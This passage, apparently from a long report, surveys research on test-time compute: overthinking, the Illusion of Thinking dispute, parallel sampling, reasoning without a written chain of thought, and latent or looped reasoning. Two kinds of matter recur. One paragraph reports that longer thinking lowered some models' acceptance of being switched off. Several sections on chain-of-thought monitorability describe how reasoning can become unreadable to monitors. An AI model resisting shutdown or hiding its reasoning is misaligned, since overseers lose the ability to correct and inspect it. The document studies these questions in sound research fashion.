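A third task was to predict students' grades from their habits. With more thinking, Claude Opus 4 gave less weight to study time, the best predictor, and more to sleep and stress. Showing it a few examples of students' habits and grades largely fixed this. On logic puzzles with many clues, all three models did worse in their longer responses when they chose how long to think. Those responses contained more second-guessing and unfocused testing of possibilities.

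The controlled results are better evidence that length causes the errors, because in the natural version a poor start can produce both a long chain and a wrong answer, even when the question is the same. When Muennighoff and colleagues sampled responses from s1-32B until one fell under a length limit, stricter limits gave higher accuracy. Their explanation was that short responses tend to be the ones that were on the right track from the beginning. Cutting a long response short wouldn't correct a bad start. R1's fall from 70% to 30% may therefore come more from bad starts than from extra thinking, but the decline of Claude Opus 4 under requested budgets is harder to explain this way.

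Thinking longer can change more than a model's accuracy. Gema and colleagues also asked models whether they would accept being switched off. With longer thinking, the share of answers that accepted it fell from 60% to 47% for Claude Sonnet 4 and rose from 72% to 76% for o3.

### The Illusion of Thinking dispute

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), published by Apple in June 2025, is the best-known criticism of reasoning models. It used four puzzles whose size could be adjusted. In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so five disks need 31 moves and ten need 1,023. In River Crossing, the player ferries pairs of people in a small boat without leaving anyone in the wrong company. The other two puzzles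 involved jumping checkers and stacking blocks.

The researchers compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without thinking, and DeepSeek-R1 with its non-reasoning relative V3, allowing up to 64,000 tokens. On the easiest puzzles, the versions without thinking did as well or better and used fewer tokens. Thinking helped on medium-sized puzzles. On large puzzles, every model's accuracy fell to nearly zero. Shortly before that point, the reasoning models began to write less, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the full solution method in the prompt didn't help.

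In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply drafted largely by Claude Opus, Lawsen (2025) blamed the tests for the models' failures. River Crossing has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, yet Shojaee and colleagues counted models as failing when they didn't solve it. Lawsen also argued that models were cutting their Hanoi answers short, and quoted one that stopped "to avoid making this too long". When he asked instead for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks, several models wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens, though he ran only a few trials.

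The objection to River Crossing is right but doesn't explain all the failures, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed with three pairs, a solvable puzzle that takes 11 moves. The argument about output limits is weaker. The solution to the eight-disk Tower of Hanoi takes about 2,550 tokens at Lawsen's own estimate of ten tokens per move, and he acknowledges that models failed well before they reached their limits.

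Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested both objections on Gemini 2.5 Pro. When they split the Tower of Hanoi into short stages, so that the model wrote only a few moves at a time, it still struggled from about eight disks. On solvable River Crossing puzzles, however, it succeeded with as many as 100 pairs and a boat that held four. The hardest cases had four or five pairs and a boat that held three, where few sequences of moves work. The number of moves is therefore a poor guide to how much thinking a puzzle needs.

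*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) offers another explanation for the Hanoi results. It asks models for the first moves of a ten-disk puzzle with shuffled labels, which rules out memorised solutions, and finds the same collapse as the number of moves grows. The results fit a build-up of small random errors, without any failure of reasoning. Simple arithmetic shows how sharp such a collapse can be:

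| Disks | Moves | Chance of a perfect solution at 99.9% accuracy per move | At 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 97% | 73% |
| 8 | 255 | 77% | 8% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% | 0.003% |

A constant error rate per move doesn't fit Apple's data, though. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with five disks and nearly always wrong with eight, so it must have made more errors per move on the larger puzzle. Shojaee and colleagues also removed the randomness from DeepSeek-R1's choice of tokens, and its accuracy still collapsed at eight disks. Most likely, the models have learned the method but apply it less reliably as the puzzle grows. Writing a short program fixes this, but a longer chain doesn't, because it adds more moves to get wrong.

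### Newer models and better models

The collapse on Tower of Hanoi, first seen in models from early 2025, has a parallel in newer ones. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) tests models including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview on nine adjustable puzzles and again reports a sharp collapse beyond a certain size. The small or negative returns to revision also come from models in use in 2026. The inverse scaling results are less certain to hold for current models. They come from Claude Opus 4, o3 and R1, which are all more than a year old, and developers have had time to train against simple distractions, so the same percentages may not apply to Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra. The general finding that more thinking can hurt has held up better, since revision made Flash's workflows worse.

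These experiments all vary the length of reasoning within one model, so they can show that the model needs its steps but not that the problem requires them. A weaker model may use thousands of tokens on false starts and corrections that a better one would skip. Repeating the experiments on newer models wouldn't remove this limit.

Yang and colleagues' data suggest that this happens. As a reference, they had a stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, answer each question once. It solved 57 of the 60 mathematics problems, against 46 for Flash. Judging from the cost of those answers and the prices in the study, Opus used roughly 5,000 output tokens per problem and Flash used 42,000. Opus therefore solved more of these problems with about an eighth as many tokens, but this isn't a controlled experiment, because the two models differ in many ways besides quality.

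## Experiments that compare one long chain with many parallel ones

In all of these experiments, the model uses the extra tokens for one line of reasoning or for revising its result. It could instead use them to make separate attempts at the same question in parallel. If that worked as well, developers could improve answers by adding machines, without needing faster ones.

The simplest parallel method is repeated sampling, in which the model answers the same question k times without seeing its other attempts. The attempts differ because the model picks its tokens partly at random. The system can then choose the most common final answer, which is called majority voting. Or it can use a verifier, such as a test suite, a proof checker or another language model, to score the attempts and submit the highest-scoring one. When each attempt is a chain of thought, researchers often call the whole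 procedure parallel thinking.

### The coverage formula

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k. Coverage, the chance that at least one succeeds, is therefore

coverage = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a model solves a problem 20% of the time. The chance that 100 attempts all fail is 0.8^100, about one in five billion, so coverage is practically 100%. If the model solves it only 0.1% of the time, the chance that all 100 fail is 0.999^100, about 90.5%, so coverage is 9.5%. Each attempt in the table costs $1.60, the same as the earlier 40,000-token chain.

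| Success rate per attempt | Coverage with 100 attempts | Attempts for 90% coverage | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | almost 100% | 11 | $18 |
| 0.1% | 9.5% | 2,302 | $3,700 |
| One in a million | 0.01% | 2.3 million | $3.7 million |

When the success rate p is small, a problem needs about 2.3 ÷ p attempts, so one with a tenth of the success rate needs ten times as many.

The formula applies to one problem at a time. If a model solves half the problems in a benchmark 40% of the time and the other half never, its average success rate is 20%, but its coverage can't exceed 50%. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) point out in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* that putting the average into the formula therefore overestimates coverage.

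*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) measured coverage, the share of problems solved by at least one attempt, with up to 10,000 attempts per problem. On a set of programming contest problems, the small model Gemma-2B's coverage rose from 0.02% with one attempt to 7.1% with 10,000. The Pythia models solved none of these problems in 10,000 attempts. On SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real software bugs, a DeepSeek model fixed 15.9% with one attempt and 56% with 250, while the best single-attempt system at the time fixed 43%. With five attempts, the DeepSeek model fixed 29.6% of the bugs, compared with 26.7% for one attempt by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at about a fifth of the cost.

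In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) compared separate attempts with successive revisions, using a Google model they had trained to revise its answers to competition mathematics problems. Revision tended to work better on easier questions, where the first answer was often nearly right. Fresh attempts or a search over different approaches helped more on harder questions. By choosing the method according to difficulty, they matched the accuracy of plain repeated sampling with about a quarter of the computation. That figure excludes the computation used to estimate difficulty, which took 2,048 attempts per question. With extra computation, the model could also beat one 14 times larger on problems the smaller model already solved some of the time. Extra computation helped very little on the hardest questions, which is consistent with the coverage formula.

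### Recognising the right answer

Coverage counts a problem as solved if any attempt is right, but a user needs to know which one. When Brown and colleagues gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct competition mathematics problems, coverage rose from 82.9% with 100 attempts to 98.44% with 10,000. When voting or a model trained to score answers picked the final answer, the largest improvement in accuracy over the same range was from 40.50% to 41.41%.

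The accuracy gained from voting levels off because extra votes don't help on questions where the model's most common answer is wrong. Suppose a question has two plausible answers and the model gives the right one 60% of the time. Three votes raise accuracy to 65%, and 101 votes raise it to 98%. If the model is right only 40% of the time, accuracy falls to 35% with three votes and 2% with 101.

Brown and colleagues read 105 chains of thought that had reached the right answer to grade-school problems, and found sound reasoning in over 90% of them. Most of these answers were therefore not lucky guesses, and a better verifier would have had sound reasoning to recognise. Even test suites can be unreliable verifiers, because in 11.3% of the SWE-bench Lite problems the tests could give different results for the same program.

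Yang and colleagues separate generating a correct attempt from selecting one. They write accuracy as coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct attempt, multiplied by the share of those problems on which the system submits a correct attempt. They had five models write three programs for each of 100 tasks, and at least one program was right in 457 of the 500 cases. When the same model then acted as a judge and chose one of the three programs, it submitted a correct one in 376 cases. Choosing the program that passed the most examples published with the task gave 453. The judge often returned no usable choice, and submitting the first available program in those cases would have raised its total to 437. In mathematics, where no such examples exist, a judge with the same fallback got 186 answers right and voting got 182, too small a difference to show that either is better.

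Selection also limits models trained to check their work. In *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026) had a 36-billion-parameter ByteDance model judge its own solutions to hard programming contest problems. With eight attempts per problem, accuracy rose from about 43% to 48% when the model judged each solution eight times instead of once. At least one attempt was correct on about 54% of the problems, so the model still failed to recognise some correct solutions.

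### Where one long chain wins

A better verifier can't help if none of the attempts finds the answer. In *Let Me Think!*, Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues (2025) constructed problems on which short chains almost always fail. The model receives a shuffled list of connections that form two separate networks and has to say which of two destinations is connected to the starting point.

In the simplest version, each network is a single path. A chain that looks up too few connections to trace either path has a 50% chance of being right, and taking a vote among 1,000 such chains doesn't improve those odds. Mirtaheri and colleagues also prove that for networks in general, voting over any polynomial number of chains of fixed length does essentially no better than guessing. The proof assumes that TC0 doesn't contain all of L, the class of problems a computer can solve with memory that grows only with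 the logarithm of the input length. A shallow circuit can produce many short chains at once and count their votes, so voting has the same limits as a single pass.

A harder version adds junctions, each with a short route onward, a long route onward and a dead end. A small transformer trained on shortest routes couldn't see far enough ahead to tell them apart, so it guessed. At the first junction it had three options, and at each later one it had four, because the unused route back also looked open. With d junctions, its chance of finding the shortest route was therefore

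p = 1 ÷ (3 × 4^(d−1))

With five junctions, p is one in 768, and the coverage formula gives about 1,770 attempts for a 90% chance of success. With ten junctions, it gives about 1.8 million. A chain that explores the network and turns back at dead ends needs to list each place at most once, so doubling the number of junctions only about doubles its length. In the experiment with five junctions, a model trained on such searches solved every task, while a model trained on shortest routes solved none with one attempt per task.

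Larger models showed the same pattern on a similar task. Three open 32-billion-parameter reasoning models needed roughly 1,000 tokens per chain before they did better than guessing, and voting only helped after that. Once the chains were long enough, gaining accuracy took less computation with more attempts than with longer chains. Mirtaheri and colleagues caution that their results cover only this kind of problem. Their exponential bound also assumes a simplified transformer that looks up the neighbours of one place at each step.

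This doesn't contradict Snell and colleagues' advice to make fresh attempts at harder questions. They measured difficulty by how often the model failed. A model can fail because it chose a bad approach, which a new attempt may avoid, whereas a short attempt at the network problems fails because it ends too soon.

### Equal tokens

On ordinary benchmarks, it is harder to predict which approach will do better. Zhang and colleagues compared parallel attempts with a single thread in which the model wrote a solution, judged it and used the criticism to write the next one. At 160,000 tokens per problem, the single thread solved about 49% of the problems and the parallel attempts solved about 45%.

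*Revisiting the Test-Time Scaling of o1-like Models* (2025) reports the opposite result. It prompted two open reasoning models to revise their answers up to 40 times and compared this with ten parallel attempts. For the same number of tokens, the parallel attempts increased coverage much more. Training may explain why this result differs from ByteDance's, since ByteDance had trained its model to judge and refine solutions, whereas the other two were only told to revise.

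Rance and colleagues found that revision with a single untrained model didn't consistently achieve higher coverage than 60 parallel attempts. When they added other models to help the process move past answers it was stuck on, its coverage was 3.3 points higher than that of parallel attempts. Building on earlier answers can therefore reach solutions that the same number of independent attempts misses, although the mixed system didn't always keep those solutions.

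### Equal waiting time

Comparing methods at equal token counts ignores the time saved by generating chains in parallel. In *Faster and Better LLMs via Latency-Aware Test-Time Scaling*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured time as well as tokens. On 500 competition mathematics problems, a single long chain from the model s1.1-32B needed about 2,500 tokens to reach 83.3% accuracy. Voting among parallel chains needed about 21,600 tokens but reached the same accuracy 1.6 times faster.

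Parallel chains can finish sooner than one long chain, even when they produce more tokens in total, because they can share each load of the model's weights from memory. Loading the weights takes longer than the arithmetic, so the processor can calculate the next token for 16 chains in almost the same time as for one. A single chain ran at 22.7 tokens per second, so 2,500 tokens took nearly two minutes. Sixteen chains could produce 21,600 tokens between them in about one minute. The advantage shrinks when the processor has no spare capacity, as may happen when a provider is already serving many customers at once. Increasing the number of chains to 64 improved accuracy only a little and made waits slightly longer.

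Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel-Probe*, report total tokens as a measure of cost and the longest sequence of tokens as a measure of the wait. They interrupted each chain at regular intervals and made it give an answer. On average, the eventual majority answer first took the lead when the chains were only 31% as long as the longest one would become. Their method stops all the chains once the leading answer has stayed the same for several checks, and drops chains that keep disagreeing with it. These are its results for Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, averaged over three mathematics contests:

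| Method | Accuracy | Total tokens | Longest sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 attempts at once | 22.8% | 945,700 | 31,600 |
| Attempts one after another, stopping early | 22.8% | 680,000 | 680,000 |
| Parallel-Probe | 23.3% | 735,300 | 20,300 |

Making the attempts one after another uses 28% fewer tokens but makes the sequence about 21 times longer. Parallel-Probe shortens the sequence by 36% and still uses 22% fewer tokens.

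When a model runs several chains on the same question, the ones that finish first are more likely to be right. *Don't Overthink it* (2025) compares the shortest and longest of several chains and finds that the shortest is up to 34.5 points more accurate. If this pattern holds for a given model, a system could save time by running several chains and keeping the first to finish, without needing a verifier.

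### How many attempts, and from which model

Most questions don't need many attempts. *On the Overscaling Curse of Parallel Thinking* (Wang, Zhang and Wang, 2026) compared the number of attempts that gave the best accuracy on a whole benchmark with the smallest number that gave the best accuracy on each question. In 78 of 84 combinations of model, benchmark and selection method, the average question needed less than half the benchmark-wide number. On some questions, accuracy fell as the number of votes grew. The measure counts a question the model always gets wrong as needing one attempt, so some of the wasted attempts were on questions the model never got right. Predicting the number of attempts for each question before the model began to write more than halved waiting time and memory use, and changed accuracy by less than 2%.

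Planning for many attempts also changes which model is worth training. Training takes about 6 × N × D operations for a model with N parameters and D tokens of training text, and writing one token takes about 2 × N. For the same training and usage budgets, a model a tenth of the size can therefore be trained on ten times as much text and make ten times as many attempts. Roberts and colleagues fitted these trade-offs to 106 small models on eight simple tasks. The best choice was a much smaller model, trained on far more text, than the usual rule of about 20 training tokens per parameter recommends. However, they measured success by coverage, which assumes that someone can always pick out the correct attempt.

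One attempt by a stronger model can cost less than several by a weaker one. In Yang and colleagues' mathematics tests, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 52 of 60 problems with three attempts and a judge, at 17.6 cents per problem. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 57 with one attempt per problem, at 10.3 cents each. At DeepSeek's off-peak rate, which is about half the peak price, Flash's attempts cost slightly less than Opus's.

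### Hybrids

Commercial systems can combine long chains with parallel ones. Zhang and colleagues cite Gemini Deep Think, which Google began rolling out in August 2025, as one that coordinates several generations, verification and search. In their own system, a single attempt used 60,000 tokens per problem and solved about 34% of the problems. Repeated refinement in one thread levelled off at about 55% with 500,000 tokens. Sixteen threads of up to 16 rounds each reached about 61% with 7.6 million tokens. At $40 per million tokens, that would cost about $300 per problem, compared with $2.40 for a single attempt. The extra threads helped because they tried approaches that further refinement of one solution hadn't produced.

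### Speed and numbers

A machine that runs 100 times faster can make 100 attempts one after another in the time 100 ordinary machines take to make them side by side. But the ordinary machines can't combine to write a single chain as long as the fast machine could write in that time. More machines can therefore substitute for a faster one only when the work divides into separate attempts and someone can recognise a good result.

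This suggests testing whether a fast system's advantage depends on speed in Bostrom's sense by giving a slower system more machines and the same deadline. If the slower system catches up, adding machines was enough, and the advantage didn't depend on that kind of speed. A short wait alone doesn't show which kind of advantage a system has, because the 16 chains in the s1.1-32B experiment together produced 16 times as many tokens per second as one chain, although no individual chain ran faster.

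The length of a chain doesn't show whether its steps had to be done in sequence. A model that spends 40,000 tokens trying five unrelated approaches in turn might do as well with five parallel chains of 8,000 tokens, and finish in a fifth of the time. But if each approach built on what the previous one revealed, the parallel chains would lose that information.

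## Tests of what models can do without writing out their reasoning

Long chains of thought and parallel attempts both improve answers by having a model write more text. If models got better only in this way, a new model that had to answer immediately would do no better than an old one. Researchers can check this by measuring how well models do without a chain of thought.

### Making a model answer at once

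The test needs questions with short answers, usually a single number. A proof wouldn't work, because a model can reason while it writes one. The prompt first shows the model ten other questions, each followed directly by its answer. With Anthropic's models, the experimenter can also write the start of the reply, "Answer:", so the model has to continue with the answer.

These tests work only if the model has not memorised the answers. Claude Opus 4.5, a model from November 2025, solved 80% to 90% of problems from well-known contests such as the AIME without writing out its reasoning, and its accuracy was unrelated to their difficulty. A model that was working out the answers would do worse on harder problems, so Opus 4.5 had very probably seen many of these problems in training. A replacement set of 907 problems came mainly from MATHCOUNTS, an American contest for middle schools, and from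 obscure Hungarian contests. Opus 4.5 solved 45% of this set and did worse on the harder problems.

Turning off a reasoning model's thinking phase is a weaker restriction than barring all written reasoning, because the model can still work through the problem in its visible reply. A "no thinking" score may therefore reflect a good deal of written reasoning. Experimenters have turned off thinking in a version of DeepSeek-R1 by inserting a fabricated block of thinking and letting the model continue from there.

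### Filler text and repeated questions

In some versions of the test, the experimenter puts extra text between the question and the answer. Opus 4.5 scored as follows on the 907 problems:

| What came before the answer | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 45% |
| The numbers from 1 to 300 | 51% |
| Rows of dots | 50% |
| 300 words of dummy Latin | 51% |
| Extra copies of the question | 51% |
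| 12,000 tokens of the model's own reasoning | 91% |

Counting to 300 helped the model solve about 50 more problems. If the numbers had no effect, a difference this large would occur by chance less than once in a million tries. To check whether the extra text was only acting as a hint to try harder, the experimenter also described the numbers as distractors that gave the model space to forget the problem, but this hardly changed the score.

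Filler adds no layers, so it can't remove the limit on how many steps a model can do in sequence, but it can still help with problems that involve many such steps. The problems in this set involve a lot of arithmetic, and the gain may come entirely from the arithmetic. Extra copies of the question may also help because a transformer processes each word using only the text up to that point. In the second copy, even the opening words can draw on the whole question.

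Models from before 2024 couldn't use filler this way without special training. Claude Opus 3, from 2024, was the first of the tested models to benefit from extra text. Too much filler often lowered the score again.

### Minutes of human work

A percentage depends on which problems are in the set, which makes it a poor way to compare generations of models. Researchers therefore convert scores into a time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long humans take, at which a model succeeds half the time. They fit an S-shaped curve to the results, which can be written as

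chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^s)

where t is the human time for a problem, h is the model's time horizon and s sets how steeply success falls as problems get longer. When t equals h, the chance is 50%. If s is 1, the model solves a third of the problems that take twice as long as its horizon and two thirds of those that take half as long.

Opus 4.5, using a chain of thought, estimated how long the median AIME qualifier would need for each of the 907 problems; nobody timed human contestants. When it had to answer immediately, given five copies of the question, it solved about half of the problems estimated to take three to four minutes, so its horizon is in that range. The horizons of GPT-3.5 and Claude Haiku 3 were too short to measure because the set had too few problems that take less than half a minute. Where filler or repetition helped, it typically lengthened the horizon by about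 0.4 doublings, or roughly a third.

The UK government's AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's work, GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take strong competition students about 40 minutes, without writing out its reasoning. No model the institute had tested before could do this for problems that would take students more than about six minutes. These times are estimates.

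The increase from six minutes to 40 is 2.7 doublings, nearly seven times the effect of filler. The doubling time is harder to estimate. Going from three or four minutes for Opus 4.5 in November 2025 to 40 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 would mean a doubling every two and a half to three months. But that calculation uses only two models, which were tested on different problems and compared with different groups of students. Most of the increase also seems to have come with a single model, so it may have been a jump rather than part of a steady trend. Customers can't easily repeat the test on GPT-6 Astra because OpenAI doesn't let them switch its reasoning off.

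Even if the 40-minute figure is twice the true value, GPT-6 Astra did far better without a chain of thought than earlier models did. Longer chains can't explain that improvement.

### The link to pretraining

One likely source of the improvement is pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. Developers measure how well it does this with a number called the loss, or with the closely related perplexity:

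loss = average of −ln(probability the model gave to the actual next token)

perplexity = e^loss

If a model gives the actual next token a probability of one in eight every time, its perplexity is 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity is better. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), describes loss as a measure of how well the raw pretrained model compresses the information in text, and notes that it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, which comes later. Loss therefore measures the model before developers train it to write long chains of thought.

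In the OpenAI study *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) found that models' ability to reason without a written chain of thought closely tracks improvements in pretraining. Models reason better without a chain when their base model, the one that pretraining produces, has lower perplexity, and some changes to the architecture also help. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, a post on the forum LessWrong, draganover (2026) collects further evidence of a strong correlation between perplexity and reasoning without a chain. The post also asks all the leading developers to publish their models' perplexities alongside their no-chain time horizons, as OpenAI has done.

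Pretraining plausibly teaches models to work without written reasoning, because books and web pages often give a result without the working. When a text says that 17 × 24 = 408, a model can predict the 408 well only if it has memorised the product or can calculate it before writing the next token. Pretraining contains an enormous number of such cases, and in each one the model has to predict the result without first writing out steps of its own.

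The correlation is weaker evidence than an experiment would be. Newer models usually have lower perplexity, but they also tend to have more parameters, better data and more reinforcement learning. Any two things that improve from year to year will correlate, and each company has only a handful of model generations to compare. The tests without written reasoning also use finished models, so training after pretraining may have contributed to the scores. A developer could separate these causes by giving base models of different perplexity the same further training.

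### Latent reasoning

A model can also take more steps without writing more. Between its layers, a transformer stores intermediate results in hidden states, which are long lists of numbers. An ordinary model feeds only the chosen token back into its first layer. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, that choice carries at most 17 bits of information, whereas a hidden state contains thousands of numbers. In latent reasoning, the model feeds hidden states back in and keeps calculating without turning them into words.

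One way to do this is to run the same layers several times before writing each token, a design called a looped transformer or recurrent depth. 新智元's *OpenAI新Transformer火了，Astra架构首次曝光* (2026), a popular Chinese article, describes a 2025 Google paper in which a model with k layers, looped L times, came close to an ordinary model with k × L layers on many reasoning tasks. For example, 12 layers looped four times would do nearly as well on those tasks as 48 separate layers, with about a quarter of the parameters.

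The article also describes a looped model with 3.5 billion parameters that matched the results of one with 50 billion when it ran enough loops. Its smaller parameter count reduces the memory needed for its weights but understates the computation it needs, because it has to do the arithmetic for every loop.

Latent reasoning is serial compute, because each loop needs the result of the one before. To measure how much of it a model can do, Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind defined opaque serial depth. It is the longest series of dependent calculations that doesn't pass through anything a person can read, such as a written token. Redwood Research's *an operationalization of opaque serial depth* turns the idea into a specific measure that companies could report. Counted simply in layers, some designs would compare as follows:

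| Design | Layers in sequence without a readable token |
|---|---|
| 50 layers, ordinary | 50 |
| 50 layers, looped twice | 100 |
| 50 layers, hidden state passed forward for 1,000 steps | 50,000 |

An ordinary model can match the last figure by writing 1,000 tokens, but it has to write a readable token after each pass. If a hidden step takes as long as a written one, both models need about 17 seconds at 60 steps per second, so latent reasoning saves time only if each hidden step achieves more than a written one.

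GPT-6 Astra may use this technique. Two days before its release, the news site The Information reported that it has recurrent depth. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, responded that the depth of computation in the company's most advanced models, including Astra, is at most about twice that of GPT-4. That limit would allow some looping, but not hundreds of hidden passes before each token. draganover argues that looping can improve performance without written reasoning more than lower perplexity does, so it may account for part of Astra's result.

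Greater depth probably doesn't account for most of the improvement. Minutes of student time don't convert directly into layers, but a model with at most twice GPT-4's depth has a no-chain horizon of 40 minutes, while some models from GPT-4's time couldn't reliably solve problems that take a student half a minute. Newer models most likely use their layers better. A model might recognise the type of problem immediately and skip the false starts that fill much of a student's 40 minutes. It might also have learned to combine steps in pairs, as in the bookshelf task, so that a calculation with many steps needs only a few rounds.

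### Gains with and without a chain

Chain of thought still helps a given model much more than filler does. It raised Opus 4.5's score by about 46 points, while counting to 300 raised it by six. The full benefit may be larger, because the score with chain of thought, 91%, is near the maximum and some of the remaining errors may be mistakes in the answer key.

A better model can do some of that reasoning without writing it out. If s in the time-horizon formula is 1 and the two sets of human times are comparable, a model with a 40-minute horizon would solve 91% of four-minute problems with no written reasoning. Opus 4.5 reached the same percentage on its whole set with 12,000 tokens of reasoning, which take more than three minutes to write at 60 tokens per second. The match is partly luck, since s could well have a different value, but it shows how a large enough gain in unwritten reasoning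 could make a chain unnecessary on problems of this length.

The tests without written reasoning therefore show that models can improve without writing more steps. The improvement still requires more computation. Pretraining takes a huge amount, and a larger model does more arithmetic for every token, including the first token of an immediate answer. Developers pay for part of this before anyone asks a question, and customers pay for the rest through the price of each token.

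The results also do not show how much of the progress on harder work has the same source. They come from contest mathematics with short answers, where a problem that takes 40 minutes counts as long. A research problem may take months of work in which each step depends on earlier ones. That is far more steps than any current model could fit into a single pass, and the solution is usually too long to write without reasoning along the way.

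On such problems, better unwritten reasoning would lead to shorter chains. GPT-6 Astra does write shorter chains, and some commentators concluded that looping had hidden the rest of its thinking. Raschka (2026) examines that idea in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*. His answer, as summarised in 机器之心's Chinese translation, *万字详解GPT-6 Astra，Sebastian Raschka带你读懂循环Transformer与隐藏的思维链*, is that a more capable model makes fewer mistakes and goes back less often, so it needs to write less. He compares two of OpenAI's earlier models, GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Sol. Luna used 80% more tokens to reach similar performance, and nobody took Sol's shorter chains as a sign of hidden thinking. If Sol needed 10,000 tokens for a problem, Luna would need 18,000. At 60 tokens per second, Sol would take just under three minutes and Luna would take five.

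## Training records: how much of the progress comes from longer reasoning

Shorter reasoning chains like those of GPT-6 Astra are recent. When developers first trained models to reason, the models' answers got longer and their scores rose at the same time. The few published records of that training are the main evidence on how much of the improvement came from the extra length.

### Rewarding correct answers

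Reinforcement learning for reasoning needs questions whose answers a program can check, such as a mathematics problem with a known result or a programming task with tests. The model attempts each question several times, and the program marks the attempts. The training software then adjusts the model's weights to make successful attempts more likely and failed ones less likely. Nobody has to write a worked solution or judge the intermediate steps.

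The best-documented case is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). DeepSeek started from its pretrained model DeepSeek-V3-Base and skipped the usual stage of training on worked examples. The model wrote 16 attempts at each question. An attempt earned one reward for a correct answer and another for putting its reasoning and its answer between the required markers. The software then scored each attempt against its group:

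advantage = (reward − group's average reward) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose all 16 attempts follow the format and four are right. If a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right attempt then has an advantage of about +1.7, and each wrong one about −0.6. If only one attempt is right, its advantage is about +3.9, so rare successes get the strongest reinforcement. If all 16 succeed or all 16 fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

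The advantage applies to the whole attempt, because the software can't identify which step led to the right answer. A useful check and a pointless detour in the same successful attempt therefore get equal credit. Over millions of attempts, though, habits that appear more often in right answers become more common. The reward doesn't depend on length, but if attempts that include checking are right more often, the model will check more, which uses more tokens.

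### Length and accuracy in DeepSeek-R1-Zero

DeepSeek-R1-Zero was trained for 10,400 steps, each using 32 questions and a total of 512 attempts. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, while its average answer to the training questions grew steadily longer. The largest gains were on hard problems. On MATH, a benchmark of competition problems in five levels of difficulty, accuracy on the three easiest levels soon reached 90% to 95% and stayed there, while accuracy on the hardest level rose from about 55% to 90%.

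DeepSeek's researchers also counted words that suggest second thoughts, such as "mistake", "verify" and "check". The count rose five- to sevenfold during training, although some of the increase may reflect longer answers. The word "wait" was almost absent at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more common after step 8,000.

Until step 8,200 of the training run, DeepSeek limited each attempt to 32,768 tokens. It then doubled the limit to 65,536, and both the average length and the accuracy jumped. This is good evidence that the old limit had been reducing the model's accuracy. It doesn't show how much of the earlier rise in accuracy depended on length, because the model's skill and the length of its attempts had been growing together from the start. To measure that, DeepSeek would need a second run in which attempts stayed as short as they were at the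 beginning.

The run took 512 chips about 198 hours and cost $202,000 by DeepSeek's estimate, not counting the pretraining of the base model. Developers pay for such a run once, but longer answers add to the cost every time the model is used. Some of the extra tokens don't improve the answer. In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the version published in *Nature*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that DeepSeek-R1, the finished model, still overthinks some simple questions. This is unsurprising, since a reward for correctness alone doesn't penalize extra tokens.

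### Ord's split

The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025), tried to separate better reasoning from longer reasoning. He compared Anthropic's reasoning model Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which he assumed was its base. The research group Epoch AI had tested the reasoning model with several thinking budgets, so Ord could draw a line of accuracy against the logarithm of tokens written. From that line, he estimated what the reasoning model would score if it wrote only as much as the base model did. The total gain then has two parts:

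total gain = (R₀ − B₀) + (R₁ − R₀)

B₀ is the base model's accuracy, R₀ is the reasoning model's accuracy at the same length, and R₁ is its accuracy with its long chains of reasoning.

On the hardest level of MATH, the reasoning model was 6 points better at equal length. Chains up to 30 times as long added another 28 points, so length accounts for 28 of the 34 points, or 82%. Thirty times the length is 4.9 doublings, which makes each doubling worth 5.7 points, nearly as much as the entire gain at equal length. Ord repeated the calculation for GPQA Diamond and for a set of practice problems modelled on the AIME:

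| Benchmark | Gain at equal length | Gain from longer chains | Share from length |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest level | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

A straight-line trend can't continue near 0% or 100%, so the last result is probably exaggerated. Ord also tried S-shaped curves, and the gain from longer reasoning was still much larger than the other gain.

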